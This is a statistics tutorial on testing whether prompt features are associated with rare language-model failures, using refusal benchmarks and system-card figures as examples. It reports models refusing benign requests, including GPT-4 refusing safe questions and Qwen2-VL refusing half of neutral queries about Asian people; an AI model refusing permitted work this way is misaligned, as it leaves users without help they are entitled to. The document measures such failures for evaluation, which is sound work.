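# Measuring whether a prompt property is associated with refusals or other rare failures in language models

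## Prompt properties, failures and the two-by-two table

A language model sometimes refuses a request it should answer, or answers one it should refuse. Evaluators test models by sending them large sets of prompts and recording the responses, and they often want to know whether such failures are more common in prompts with a particular feature, such as a topic, a language, a named group of people or a phrase. This involves two yes-or-no variables. The prompt property is whether the prompt has the feature, and the failure is whether the response went wrong in the way under study. Together they sort every prompt into one of four cells, and the counts in those cells form a two-by-two table. The main difficulty is that the failure column may hold only a handful of cases out of thousands. Medical statisticians, who have long used such tables to compare treatments, face the same difficulty when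 they study rare side effects.

Sometimes an association is obvious without any statistics. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types. One type asks for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, fully refused 13 of those 25 questions and only 3 of the other 225. Other associations are less obvious. For example, a model may refuse medical questions slightly more often in Swahili than in English, or decline a protein-design task more often when the protein comes from a dangerous pathogen rather than a human.

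### Which response counts as the failure

Whether a refusal is a failure depends on the prompt. Röttger and colleagues paired their safe questions with 200 unsafe ones, made by the smallest edit that would make the request harmful. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". Refusing a safe question is a failure, and so is complying with an unsafe one. The researchers added the unsafe set because a model that complied with everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index for current models and explains that it also scores answers to harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first.

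The two failures can move in opposite directions in the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the new model, covers harmful and benign prompts in the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without any standing instructions, the model gave a harmful response to 5.33% of harmful prompts and refused none of the benign ones. With the instructions that Anthropic uses in its consumer chat product, harmful responses fell to 0.47% and refusals of benign prompts rose to 0.34%. An evaluator who counted refusals across both prompt sets would mix correct refusals with mistaken ones. Any property more common among the harmful prompts would then seem to provoke refusals, even in a model that made no mistakes.

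Some prompts have no agreed right answer. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Within each set the task stays the same, but the target changes from a human protein to one from a high-priority pathogen, and then to one from a tightly regulated agent or toxin. They present all of these as legitimate research requests, yet one of their scores credits a model for refusing the third kind. A laboratory whose automated pipeline stops at each refusal might well count those refusals as failures. As a firmer reference point, *RefusalBench* also includes 15 prompts with an explicitly harmful aim and no defensive or medical framing. Three of the 19 models each refused only one of 75 attempts at these. Artificial Analysis avoids the problem by restricting its index to harms that almost everyone condemns. An evaluator has to decide which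 responses are failures before counting them.

### How rare failures are

*HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical benchmark, shows how few failures an evaluator may have to work with. It contains 1,000 examples in each of nine languages, and it measured how often four commercial models refused its open-ended questions. A response counted as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and offered nothing of substance. Each model gave 400 responses per language, or 3,600 in all. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, refused 16 times (0.44%), with eight refusals in Zulu, six in Swahili, one each in Chinese and Thai, and none in the other five languages. GPT-5.4 refused twice (0.06%), o4-mini once (0.03%) and Gemini-3-Flash never.

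When the prompt property is being in Swahili, GPT-4o refused 6 of 400 prompts with the property (1.5%) and 10 of 3,200 without it (0.31%). Swahili therefore looks associated with refusals, and the association looks stronger for Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused only two prompts, one in Portuguese and one in Japanese, which is too few to suggest a pattern. Gemini-3-Flash refused none, so its table provides no evidence of a difference between languages but cannot rule out a small one.

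Recent system cards give rates of the same order. Anthropic tested benign prompts about sensitive subjects, sent without standing instructions, and reports refusal rates of 0.59% for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.09% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01% for Claude Fable 5, alongside the 0% for Fable 5.1. At 0.09%, an evaluator would need more than 1,100 prompts to expect one refusal.

Refusals are common on some prompt sets, and the choice of prompt set matters as much as the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 2.3% for Beam, 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B on 100,000 prompts sampled at random from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Some of those refusals may be correct, since the collection probably contains some harmful requests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models of the Qwen 3.5 family answered only 78–84% of benign questions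 chosen to lie close to the boundary of what a model should answer. Most of the standard methods agree when failures are that common, but they disagree when there are a dozen failures or fewer.

### The running example

We use one invented table throughout. An evaluator sends a model 2,000 benign prompts, 400 with some property and 1,600 without it. The model refuses six prompts in each group.

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
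|---|---|---|---|
| With the property | 6 | 394 | 400 |
| Without the property | 6 | 1,594 | 1,600 |
| Total | 12 | 1,988 | 2,000 |

The refusal rate is 1.5% with the property and 0.375% without it. The row and column totals (400, 1,600, 12 and 1,988) are called the margins. The fourfold difference in rates is based on only twelve refusals. If the model had refused three prompts in the first row instead of six, the rate there would have been 0.75%.

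The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no association: both groups share one long-run refusal rate, and the gap in the table is luck. To see how much luck that takes, suppose that twelve of the 2,000 prompts drew a refusal and that the property had nothing to do with which twelve. The 400 prompts with the property make up a fifth of the set, so on average they would contain 2.4 of the refusals. The probability that they contain exactly k is

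P(k) = C(400, k) × C(1600, 12 − k) / C(2000, 12),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding this up for k = 6, 7 and so on to 12 gives 0.019. That is the p-value, the probability, if there were no association, of data at least as extreme as those observed. Nothing at the low end adds to it, because even zero refusals among the 400 would be a more likely result (about 7%) than exactly six (1.5%). A p-value of 0.019 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1.9% chance of being true. That chance also depends on how plausible the association was before anyone ran the test.

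Evaluators usually report an association when the p-value is at most 0.05. The false alarm rate, which statisticians call the type I error rate, is how often following such a rule leads them to report an association when there is none. In this table, five refusals among the 400 would give a p-value of 0.072 and six give 0.019, with no possible result in between. Evaluators would therefore report an association only at six or more, and with twelve refusals in total, the false alarm rate is 1.9%. A test is exact if its false alarm rate is guaranteed not to exceed the stated level at any sample size. This test is exact, but the drawback is that its false alarm rate stays well below the 5% allowed.

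Power is the probability that a test detects an association of a given size. Suppose the true rates are 1.5% and 0.375%. Each group then produces six refusals on average, so each refusal is about equally likely to come from either group. If a repeat of the study also produced twelve refusals, there would be about a 61% chance that six or more came from the 400, so about two in five such repeats would fail to detect a real fourfold difference.

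A confidence interval gives a range of values for the true rate that are compatible with the data. The 95% Wilson interval, a common choice, is 0.69% to 3.2% for the group with the property and 0.17% to 0.82% for the group without it. These intervals overlap slightly even though the p-value is below 0.05. This can happen because comparing two separate intervals is cruder than using a test or an interval for the difference itself.

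The 95% is the method's stated coverage, which is how often its intervals should contain the true value. When failures are rare, the actual coverage can be much lower. The formula in most introductory textbooks is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of prompts. With no refusals, p is zero and so are both ends of the interval. Suppose the 400 prompts had the same true rate as the rest, 0.375%. They would produce no refusals about 22% of the time, and the interval would miss the true rate each time, so its coverage could be at most about 78%. Weidener and colleagues chose Wilson intervals for their refusal rates because the coverage of these intervals stays close to the stated level when a rate is near 0 or 1.

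### How the four counts arise

Several kinds of study can produce the same twelve refusals. The kind of study determines which quantities the evaluator can estimate and affects how they should calculate a test's p-value.

In most benchmarks the evaluator fixes only the group sizes. *XSTEST* has 25 safe questions of each type, *RefusalBench* has 47 prompts at each level of risk, and the refusal analysis in *HealMed* has 400 responses per language from each model. The refusal counts in two groups then behave like independent binomial variables, each with its own probability of refusal. Such a study estimates the failure rate within each group, but the overall rate also depends on the mix of prompts the evaluator chose. In the running example the overall rate is 0.6%, but it would have been about 0.94% with the same two group rates and 1,000 prompts in each group. Likewise, GPT-4o's overall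 rate of 0.44% in *HealMed* gives equal weight to nine languages, and few real services have users spread evenly across them.

An evaluator who takes a random sample of real use fixes only the total number of prompts. For its WildChat sample, the *Beam Model Technical Report* kept English, single-turn prompts, removed duplicates and very long texts, and drew 100,000 at random. If someone later sorted those prompts by whether they name a drug, the number that name one and the number refused would both depend on chance. The counts in all four cells would vary together, following a multinomial distribution. The evaluator can also use such a sample to estimate how common the property is and how often the model refuses overall, at least for traffic like that in the collection. But a rare property may turn up in too few prompts to compare.

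Evaluators rarely fix both margins in practice. They would do so if they ran groups of 400 and 1,600 prompts, ranked the responses by how much they resembled refusals, and marked exactly the top twelve. The group sizes and the number of marked responses would then be set in advance, so any one cell would determine the other three. The formula for P(k) above describes this situation, but analysts often apply it to tables from the other designs too, treating the number of refusals they observed as though they had fixed it beforehand.

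A study can also sample failures and non-failures separately, then check which prompts have the property. Epidemiologists call this a case-control study. It suits a company that has logged millions of responses and can easily find the refusals, but needs a person to read each prompt to decide whether it has the property. In the running example, the evaluator could keep all twelve refusals and a random tenth of the 1,988 answered prompts, leaving about 211 prompts to read instead of 2,000. Among the answered prompts in the sample, about 39 would have the property and 159 would not. The refusal rates in the sample would be about 13% with the property and 3.6% without it, but these rates are meaningless because they depend on how many answered prompts the evaluator chose to include. The sample still shows how common the property is within each group. Half of the refusals have it, compared with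 about a fifth of the answered prompts, as in the full table. The odds ratio, one of the measures in the next section, can be calculated from these two proportions alone.

### Association, prediction and cause

A two-by-two table can establish only an association, which means that the failure rate differs between prompts with the property and prompts without it. A property can be associated with refusals and still predict them poorly. If the 1.5% and 0.375% in the running example were exactly right, a filter that flagged every prompt with the property as a likely refusal would be wrong 394 times out of 400, and it would miss half of the refusals. An association also doesn't show that the property causes refusals, which would mean that adding it to a prompt, or removing it, changes how often the model refuses. Prompts that name a drug may also tend to ask about doses, and if the doses are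 what set off the refusals, asking about a dose is a confounder. Even if a prompt's language did affect the refusal rate, the source of the effect could be unclear, and *HealMed* cautions that its refusal rates may reflect the providers' policies as well as the models' own behaviour. A property that does cause refusals can still be nearly useless for predicting them if it causes only one in every hundred prompts to be refused.

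## Measures of effect: risk difference, risk ratio, odds ratio and phi

In the running example, the model refused 1.5% of prompts with the property and 0.375% of prompts without it. Evaluators can summarize this gap in a single number in several ways, and the choice can change which of two associations looks stronger. Let a and b be the numbers of refused and answered prompts with the property, and c and d the same counts for prompts without it. Here a = 6, b = 394, c = 6 and d = 1,594. The two refusal rates are p₁ = a/(a + b) and p₀ = c/(c + d).

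| Measure | Formula | Running example | Value if no association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₀ | 1.125 percentage points | 0 |
| Risk ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 4.0 | 1 |
| Odds ratio | [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)] = ad/(bc) | 4.05 | 1 |
| Phi | (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] | 0.058 | 0 |

The names come from medicine, where the risk is the probability of falling ill. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, here 6/394 with the property and 6/1,594 without it. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two variables coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the running example, its numerator is 6 × 1,594 − 394 × 6 = 7,200 and its denominator is about 123,563.

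### Why the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when failures are rare

Rearranging the formula for the odds ratio gives

odds ratio = risk ratio × (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁).

When both failure rates are small, 1 − p₀ and 1 − p₁ are both close to 1, and so is the factor on the right. In the running example, that factor is 0.99625/0.985, or 1.011, so a risk ratio of 4.0 corresponds to an odds ratio of 4.05. Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006), in *Authors' Reply*, used the same algebra to answer a critic who thought their odds ratio was a poor approximation of a risk ratio. In their example, a disease affects 2.5% of people with a trait and 1% of people without it, so the risk ratio is 2.5 and the odds ratio is 2.54.

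The error from using the odds ratio to approximate the risk ratio is bounded when both rates are low. *Doubly Robust Proximal Causal Inference under Confounded Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2022) shows that if both rates are below some value δ, the risk ratio divided by the odds ratio lies between 1 − δ and 1/(1 − δ). *Improved Risk Ratio Approximation by Complementary Log-Log Models* (2025) gives rates of at most 10% as an example of a rare outcome. For rates in that range, the odds ratio exceeds the risk ratio by at most about 11%.

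Some models refuse far more often than that. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, showed six vision-language models, which take both images and text, pictures of people from five demographic groups and asked neutral questions about them. Four of the models refused at most 2.2% of the queries about any group. A fifth, Qwen2-VL, refused 50.8% of queries about Asian people and 35.4% of queries about Black people. Each group had 1,000 responses (ten images, ten prompts and ten repeats), which gives this table:

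| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 508 | 492 | 1,000 |
| Black | 354 | 646 | 1,000 |

The risk ratio is 1.44, but the odds ratio is 1.88, because the factor is now 0.646/0.492, or 1.31. Someone who mistook the odds ratio for a risk ratio would multiply 35.4% by 1.88 and expect the model to refuse 67% of the queries about Asian people. When the two ratios differ, the odds ratio is always further from 1, so this mistake exaggerates the association.

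### Counting answers instead of refusals

An evaluator could equally report how often the model answered. In the running example, it answered 98.5% of prompts with the property and 99.625% of prompts without it. The risk difference changes sign, to −1.125 percentage points, and so does phi. The odds ratio becomes its reciprocal, 1/4.05, or 0.247. But the risk ratio becomes 0.989, not 1/4. The model is therefore both four times as likely to refuse a prompt with the property and only 1.1% less likely to answer it.

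Fay and Hunsberger (2021), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, use this to test a measure. Swapping both the group labels and the labels "success" and "failure" should leave the measure unchanged. The risk difference and the odds ratio pass, but the risk ratio doesn't.

They illustrate this with a trial of the antibiotic doxycycline against a parasitic worm. After 12 months, 67 of 69 treated patients had cleared the parasite from their blood, compared with 10 of 63 untreated patients. Treated patients were therefore 6.12 times as likely to clear the parasite, but untreated patients were 29.0 times as likely to still have it (53 of 63, compared with 2 of 69). How large the treatment's effect looks depends on which outcome the researcher counts.

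The odds ratio in this trial is about 178, which is 6.12 × 29.0. In general, the odds ratio is the product of two risk ratios, one for failures and one for successes with the groups the other way round. When failures are rare, nearly every prompt gets an answer, so the ratio of the answer rates is close to 1 and the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the refusal rates. The odds ratio treats the two outcomes symmetrically, but this makes it hard to interpret when neither is rare, as in this trial, where neither group was 178 times as likely as the other to have either outcome.

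The choice of outcome matters most when an evaluator asks whether a property has a larger effect in one model or language than in another. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) estimated how often the measures disagree on this by drawing risks at random. About one in six comparisons based on the risk ratio would reverse if the researcher counted the opposite outcome, so it is safest to decide before the analysis to count failures. When all the risks were below 10%, the odds ratio agreed with the risk ratio more than 99% of the time, but with the risk difference only about 92% of the time. When failures are rare, the choice between the two ratios therefore matters little, but the choice between a ratio and the risk difference still matters.

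### Phi and its ceiling

Phi often can't get close to 1, so a phi of 0.058 can seem more negligible than it is when researchers read it on the usual correlation scale, where 1 is a perfect association. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) proves that phi equals 1 only when the two events always occur together. In the running example, the model would have to refuse every prompt with the property and no others, which is impossible when 400 prompts have the property and the model refuses only twelve.

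The strongest positive association that these margins allow is for all twelve refusals to fall among the 400. Then a = 12, b = 388, c = 0 and d = 1,600. The numerator of phi is 12 × 1,600 = 19,200, and the denominator depends only on the margins, so it is still 123,563. The ceiling is therefore 0.155. More generally, if a share p of prompts have the property and a smaller share q of them fail, the ceiling is

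√[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))].

*Network constraints on the mixing patterns of binary node metadata* (2019) derives an equivalent formula for a problem about networks. The maximum possible phi falls roughly in proportion to the square root of the failure rate. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.09% for Claude Opus 5. At that rate, phi could not exceed 0.06 if a fifth of prompts had the property.

Comparing phi across tables can therefore be badly misleading. In the table for Qwen2-VL, phi is also 0.155, although the risk ratio is only 1.44. An evaluator could not tell from phi alone whether they had that table or one in which every refusal fell in the group with the property.

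Pohle and colleagues give an example from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93. The disease killed 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients and 2 of 199 vaccinated ones, a risk ratio of about 12, yet phi is only 0.23. Pohle and colleagues recommend against using phi to measure dependence. One of their alternatives is Cole's coefficient, which for a positive association is phi divided by its ceiling. It is 0.83 for the smallpox table and 0.375 for the running example.

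Cole's coefficient has its own problem when failures are very rare. It reaches 1 or −1 as soon as any cell of the table is empty. If a model refused just one prompt out of 2,000, the coefficient would be 1 if that prompt had the property and −1 if it did not. Either way, a single refusal would look like a perfect association. (The odds ratio would be infinite or zero.)

#### Cramér's V and refusals by demographic group

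Some prompt properties have more than two values, such as a user's level of education. For these, researchers often report Cramér's V:

V = √[χ² / (n × min(k − 1, l − 1))].

Here n is the number of prompts, and k and l are the numbers of rows and columns. The chi-squared statistic, χ², is the sum over all cells of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count, where the expected counts assume no association. In a two-by-two table, V is the absolute value of phi, so it has the same upper limit and doesn't show which group fared worse.

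In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026) used V to measure how strongly refusals were associated with a persona's traits. They asked six language models to complete a questionnaire on abortion stigma while playing 627 invented women who varied in age, race, education and religiosity. Only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused outright. The researchers ran each persona three times and counted it as refused if the model refused at least once, which happened for 107 personas (17.1%). V was 0.46 for education, 0.42 for race, 0.37 for religiosity and 0.36 for age.

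The refusal rates for each education level are more informative than the single value of 0.46. The model refused 61.2% of personas who had not finished high school, 34.8% of those with only a high-school education, 4.2% of those with some college and 17.3% of those with a degree. The single value does not show which group the model refused most, or that it refused personas with a degree more often than those with some college.

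These counts also show how much phi depends on how common refusals are. If the property is that the persona did not finish high school, the model refused 30 of the 49 personas with the property and 77 of the other 578. The risk ratio is 4.6, not much higher than in the running example, but phi is 0.34, almost six times as high. Most of the difference in phi arises because this model refused 17.1% of the personas rather than 0.6%.

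Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked three models to diagnose a medical image without attaching one, so giving a diagnosis instead of declining was the failure. Each model answered 1,300 prompts per type of image, 100 for each of 12 demographic descriptions and 100 with no description. With samples that large, p-values alone are a poor guide to the strength of an association, so Vohra also reported V, which ranged from 0.20 to 0.92 where the association was statistically significant.

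V was highest, at 0.92, for Claude Opus 4.7 on skin moles. The model diagnosed melanoma in 94 of the 100 responses to a "65-year-old white man" and almost always declined otherwise. The association is extremely strong, but V could be this high only because the number of failures, about 100, was close to the number of prompts with that description. If the description had appeared in half of the prompts and failures had been rare, V would have been small even if every failure had occurred in those prompts.

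### What happens when the evaluator samples by outcome

In a case-control study, the evaluator keeps a fraction f of the failures and a fraction g of the non-failures, chosen without regard to the property. On average, the four cells become fa, gb, fc and gd. The odds ratio in the sample is

(fa × gd) / (gb × fc) = ad/(bc).

Both f and g cancel, so the odds ratio is the same as in the full table. The risk ratio in the sample is

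[fa/(fa + gb)] / [fc/(fc + gd)] = (a/c) × (fc + gd)/(fa + gb).

Here f and g do not cancel, so unless the two failure rates are equal, the result depends on how many answered prompts the evaluator kept. The same is true of the risk difference and phi. The next table shows the running example if the evaluator keeps all twelve refusals and the answered prompts split exactly as expected.

| Answered prompts kept | Risk difference (percentage points) | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Phi |
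|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,988 | 1.1 | 4.00 | 4.05 | 0.058 |
| One in ten | 9.6 | 3.64 | 4.05 | 0.170 |
| Twelve | 33.2 | 1.86 | 4.05 | 0.317 |

The odds ratio is the same whether one compares the odds of failure between prompts with and without the property, or the odds of having the property between failures and non-failures. Half of the refused prompts have the property, so their odds of having it are 1. Among the answered prompts, the odds are 394/1,594, or 0.247, so the odds ratio is 1/0.247, or 4.05. Because failures are rare, this approximates the risk ratio.

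The approximation is unnecessary if the comparison sample comes from all prompts instead of only answered ones. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) explains that the same calculation then estimates the risk ratio. In a random tenth of all 2,000 prompts, about 40 would have the property and 160 would not. Dividing the refusals in each group by these numbers gives (6/40)/(6/160) = 4.0. *Distributional interaction* points out that this holds however common the outcome is. For Qwen2-VL, sampling from all prompts would give 1.44 instead of 1.88.

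All of this requires the chance of selection to depend only on the outcome. Suppose an evaluator searches logs for refusals with a list of English phrases, and the search finds 90% of refusals in English but only 45% of refusals in Somali. The fraction f then differs between the two rows and no longer cancels, so the estimated odds ratio for Somali relative to English is half its true value.

Changing the share of prompts that have the property is less harmful. If an evaluator adds more prompts with the property, the failure rate within each group stays the same on average, and so do the risk difference, risk ratio and odds ratio, but phi can change. With the failure rates in the running example, phi would fall from 0.058 to 0.037 if 5% of prompts had the property instead of 20%.

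### Which measure answers which question

The risk difference is the natural starting point for estimating how many users are affected. For every 10,000 prompts with the property, the model refuses about 112 more than for every 10,000 without it. A risk ratio of 4.0 can't provide this number, because rates of 0.04% and 0.01% have the same ratio but differ by only three refusals per 10,000. An odds ratio alone can't provide it either. The evaluator also needs to know how common the property is in real use. If a service receives a million prompts a day, the difference amounts to about 112 extra refusals a day when 1% of prompts have the property and 2,250 when 20% do. The number of affected users will be lower if some of them send several such prompts.

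**How much worse does the model treat one group?** The risk ratio and the risk difference can rank the same two disparities in opposite orders. The ratio is larger in the running example than for Qwen2-VL (4.0 and 1.44), but the difference is smaller (1.1 and 15.4 percentage points). The ratio suits questions about relative treatment, such as whether speakers of one language face several times as many refusals as speakers of another. The difference better reflects what a typical member of the group experiences. In the running example, 98.5% of prompts with the property still get an answer. Reporting both groups' failure rates lets readers calculate either measure. The rates also remain meaningful if the model refuses nothing, in which case the difference is zero and the risk ratio is undefined.

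A large ratio is a poor guide to which property best flags failures. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* (Jakobsdottir, Gorin and colleagues, 2009) considered how well a genetic marker could identify people with a disease. If a yes-or-no marker catches 80% of cases, it also wrongly flags about 73% of healthy people when the odds ratio is 1.5, 29% when it is 10, and 7% when it is 50. If a prompt property with an odds ratio of 50 caught 80% of refusals in a model that refuses 0.6% of prompts, only about 6% of the flagged prompts would be refusals, because answered prompts are so much more numerous.

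An evaluator choosing a flag needs to know the share of failures it catches and the share of flagged prompts that fail. The following table compares the property in the running example with two other invented properties of the same 2,000 prompts.

| Property | Prompts with it | Refusals among them | Risk ratio | Phi | Share of refusals caught | Share of flagged prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
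| Running example | 400 | 6 | 4.0 | 0.058 | 50% | 1.5% |
| Rare phrase | 10 | 3 | 66 | 0.270 | 25% | 30% |
| Common topic | 1,200 | 12 | Infinite | 0.063 | 100% | 1% |

The common topic has the highest risk ratio but would flag 60% of all prompts. The rare phrase has by far the highest phi. Flagging failures is the only task for which Pohle and colleagues recommend phi, because a perfect flag coincides exactly with the failures. Machine-learning researchers already use phi to score classifiers and call it the Matthews correlation coefficient. But phi doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is. The rare phrase misses nine of the twelve refusals, so an evaluator who has to find every refusal and can check 1,200 prompts would do better with the common topic.

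## Significance tests for independent prompts

The model in the running example refused six of the 400 prompts with the property and six of the 1,600 without it. There are several standard ways to calculate a p-value for such a table, and they give answers between 0.005 and 0.038. All of them start from the null hypothesis that the two groups share one refusal rate. They also assume that the prompts are independent, so that once the rate is known, the outcome for one prompt carries no information about the outcome for another. (Matched pairs of prompts need different tests, which a later section covers.)

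A one-sided test counts extreme results in only one direction, here an excess of refusals among the prompts with the property. It is appropriate if the evaluator decided before seeing the data that only an excess would matter. An evaluator who would report a difference in either direction needs a two-sided test. The p-value of 0.019 calculated earlier for this table is one-sided.

### Pearson's chi-squared test

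Pearson's test uses the chi-squared statistic introduced above for Cramér's V, which compares the observed counts with the counts expected if there were no association. The overall refusal rate is 0.6%, so the expected counts are 2.4 refusals and 397.6 answers with the property, and 9.6 refusals and 1,590.4 answers without it. Each observed count differs from its expected count by 3.6, so

χ² = 3.6²/2.4 + 3.6²/397.6 + 3.6²/9.6 + 3.6²/1,590.4 = 5.40 + 0.03 + 1.35 + 0.01 = 6.79.

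If there is no association and the sample is large, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. It has one degree of freedom because, once the row and column totals are known, any one cell determines the other three. Under this distribution, the probability of a value of 6.79 or more is 0.0092, which is the two-sided p-value.

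The same test can be written as a comparison of two rates:

Z = (p₁ − p₀) / √[p(1 − p)(1/400 + 1/1,600)],

where p is the overall refusal rate. Here Z is 0.01125/0.00432, or 2.61, and its square is 6.79. Statisticians call Z the pooled score statistic, because it uses one rate for both groups when estimating the random variation.

The approximation is doubtful for this table. A common rule of thumb requires every expected count to be at least 5, and one of these is 2.4. That cell contributes 5.40 of the chi-squared statistic's 6.79. The number of refusals in it can fall at most 2.4 below its expected value but can rise up to 9.6 above it, so its distribution has a longer tail on the right. The normal curve is symmetric, so it underestimates the probability of large excesses.

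### Yates's correction

In 1934, Frank Yates proposed a correction for a different flaw in the approximation. Refusal counts are whole numbers, but the normal curve is continuous. If each whole number is drawn as a bar one unit wide, the bar for six refusals runs from 5.5 to 6.5, so "six or more" starts at 5.5. Yates therefore subtracted 0.5 from the size of each difference before squaring it. In the running example, the differences fall from 3.6 to 3.1, the statistic falls from 6.79 to 5.04, and the p-value rises to 0.025.

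The correction does not fix the lack of symmetry. The corrected estimate of the probability of six or more refusals among the 400 prompts is half of 0.025, or about 0.012, while the exact probability, given twelve refusals in total, is 0.019. The normal curve used for the estimate also gives a probability of nearly 2% to a negative number of refusals.

### Fisher's exact test

Ronald Fisher's test avoids the normal curve altogether. Suppose that both groups have the same refusal rate θ. The probability of k refusals in the group with the property and 12 − k in the other is the product of two binomial probabilities,

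C(400, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ × C(1600, 12 − k) θ¹²⁻ᵏ (1 − θ)¹⁵⁸⁸⁺ᵏ.

The powers of θ and 1 − θ combine to θ¹² and (1 − θ)¹⁹⁸⁸. The probability of twelve refusals among all 2,000 prompts, however the refusals are split between prompts with and without the property, is C(2000, 12) θ¹² (1 − θ)¹⁹⁸⁸. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the probability of k refusals with the property, given twelve in total. This is the formula for P(k) in the first section, known as the hypergeometric distribution. The unknown rate θ cancels, so the evaluator does not need to estimate it.

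| Refusals with the property | Probability if no association |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.068 |
| 1 | 0.206 |
| 2 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.237 |
| 4 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 0.053 |
| 6 | 0.015 |
| 7 or more | 0.004 |

The last two rows add up to the one-sided p-value of 0.019. The same calculation works for any total number of refusals. Since the false alarm rate stays within the stated level for each total, it also stays within that level overall. The test is therefore exact even though evaluators rarely fix the total in advance.

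Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to treat the total number of refusals as fixed. Fay and Hunsberger recount Yates's defence that the total gives almost no information about whether the two rates differ. For example, knowing that a model refused twelve prompts out of 2,000 tells us little about which group those prompts came from. The drawback is that fixing the total leaves only 13 possible results in the running example, which explains the gap noted earlier between p-values of 0.072 and 0.019.

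A random draw can close that gap. An evaluator using a 5% threshold could always report an association at six or more refusals and report one with 58% probability at exactly five. The false alarm rate would then be exactly 5% among tables with twelve refusals. Few people would accept a finding that depended on such a draw. Fay and Hunsberger give an example with one success in six in one group and seven in nine in the other, where the randomized test finds an association 70.3% of the time. Two researchers analysing the same data would disagree 41.7% of the time.

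### Two definitions of the two-sided p-value

In a two-sided Fisher test, the evaluator must decide which results in the opposite direction are as extreme as the observed one. The Fisher–Irwin definition adds up the probabilities of all results that are no more likely than the observed one. The observed result, six refusals, has a probability of 0.015. The most extreme result in the other direction, zero refusals, has a probability of 0.068, so the sum excludes it. The two-sided p-value is therefore 0.019, the same as the one-sided value.

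The other common definition doubles the smaller one-sided p-value, which gives 0.038. Both calculations are correct. With rare failures and a small group, they often differ by a factor of two, because there may be no result in the opposite direction that is unlikely enough for the first definition to include.

According to Fay and Hunsberger, the statistical packages R and SAS report the Fisher–Irwin p-value by default but pair it with a confidence interval that matches the doubled p-value. An evaluator can therefore get a p-value below 0.05 alongside a 95% interval that includes the value for no association. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, also warns users of its Fisher test that there are other definitions of the two-sided p-value.

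Under the Fisher–Irwin definition, a test can reject no association (an odds ratio of 1) even though the matching confidence interval includes 1. Fay and Hunsberger compare 7 events among 262 people with 30 among 494. The p-value is 0.04996 for an odds ratio of 1, but 0.05005 for 0.99 and 0.05006 for 1.01. At the 5% level, the test therefore rejects an odds ratio of 1 but not one slightly lower or higher. The matching 95% interval, from 0.177 to 1.014, includes 1 because leaving it out would create a gap in the interval.

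Fay and Hunsberger generally recommend doubling, because researchers who find a difference nearly always want to say which group has the higher rate. An evaluator who names a direction only when the doubled p-value is at most 0.05 has at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly claiming an excess in that direction. With the Fisher–Irwin p-value, the limit is 5%. An evaluator who would report an association only if the property increased refusals can use the one-sided p-value of 0.019 instead.

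### The mid-p-value

The mid-p-value counts only half the probability of the observed result, plus the full probability of anything more extreme. In the running example, the one-sided value is

0.0038 + 0.0153/2 = 0.0114.

Doubling it gives 0.023. Under the Fisher–Irwin definition, the two-sided mid-p-value is also 0.0114, because no result in the other direction counts.

The mid-p-value counts only half the probability of the observed result because ordinary p-values for counts tend to be too large. If there is no association, a p-value from continuous data averages exactly one half, and so does the mid-p-value. Fisher's one-sided p-value averages more than that because it includes the full probability of the observed result.

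The mid-p test is not exact, so its false alarm rate can exceed the chosen threshold. With twelve refusals in total and five among the 400 prompts, the one-sided mid-p-value is 0.046, so an evaluator using a 5% threshold would report an association at five or more refusals. If there were no association, that would happen in 7.2% of tables with twelve refusals. Other totals have lower false alarm rates, which may bring the average to 5% or less, but this is not guaranteed.

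### Barnard's test

George Barnard proposed an exact test in the 1940s that does not treat the total number of refusals as fixed. Statisticians call it unconditional for this reason. With groups of 400 and 1,600 prompts, there are 401 × 1,601 = 642,001 possible tables, and the test uses all of them:

1. Rank the tables by how strongly each one suggests an association.
2. Choose a common refusal rate θ and add up the probabilities of the observed table and every table that ranks at least as high.
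3. Repeat this for every θ between 0 and 1, and take the largest total as the p-value.

In symbols,

p-value = max over θ of Σ C(400, x) C(1600, y) θˣ⁺ʸ (1 − θ)²⁰⁰⁰⁻ˣ⁻ʸ,

where x and y are the numbers of refusals with and without the property, and the sum covers the tables selected in step 2. Taking the maximum keeps the test exact, since the true rate, whatever it is, cannot give a larger total.

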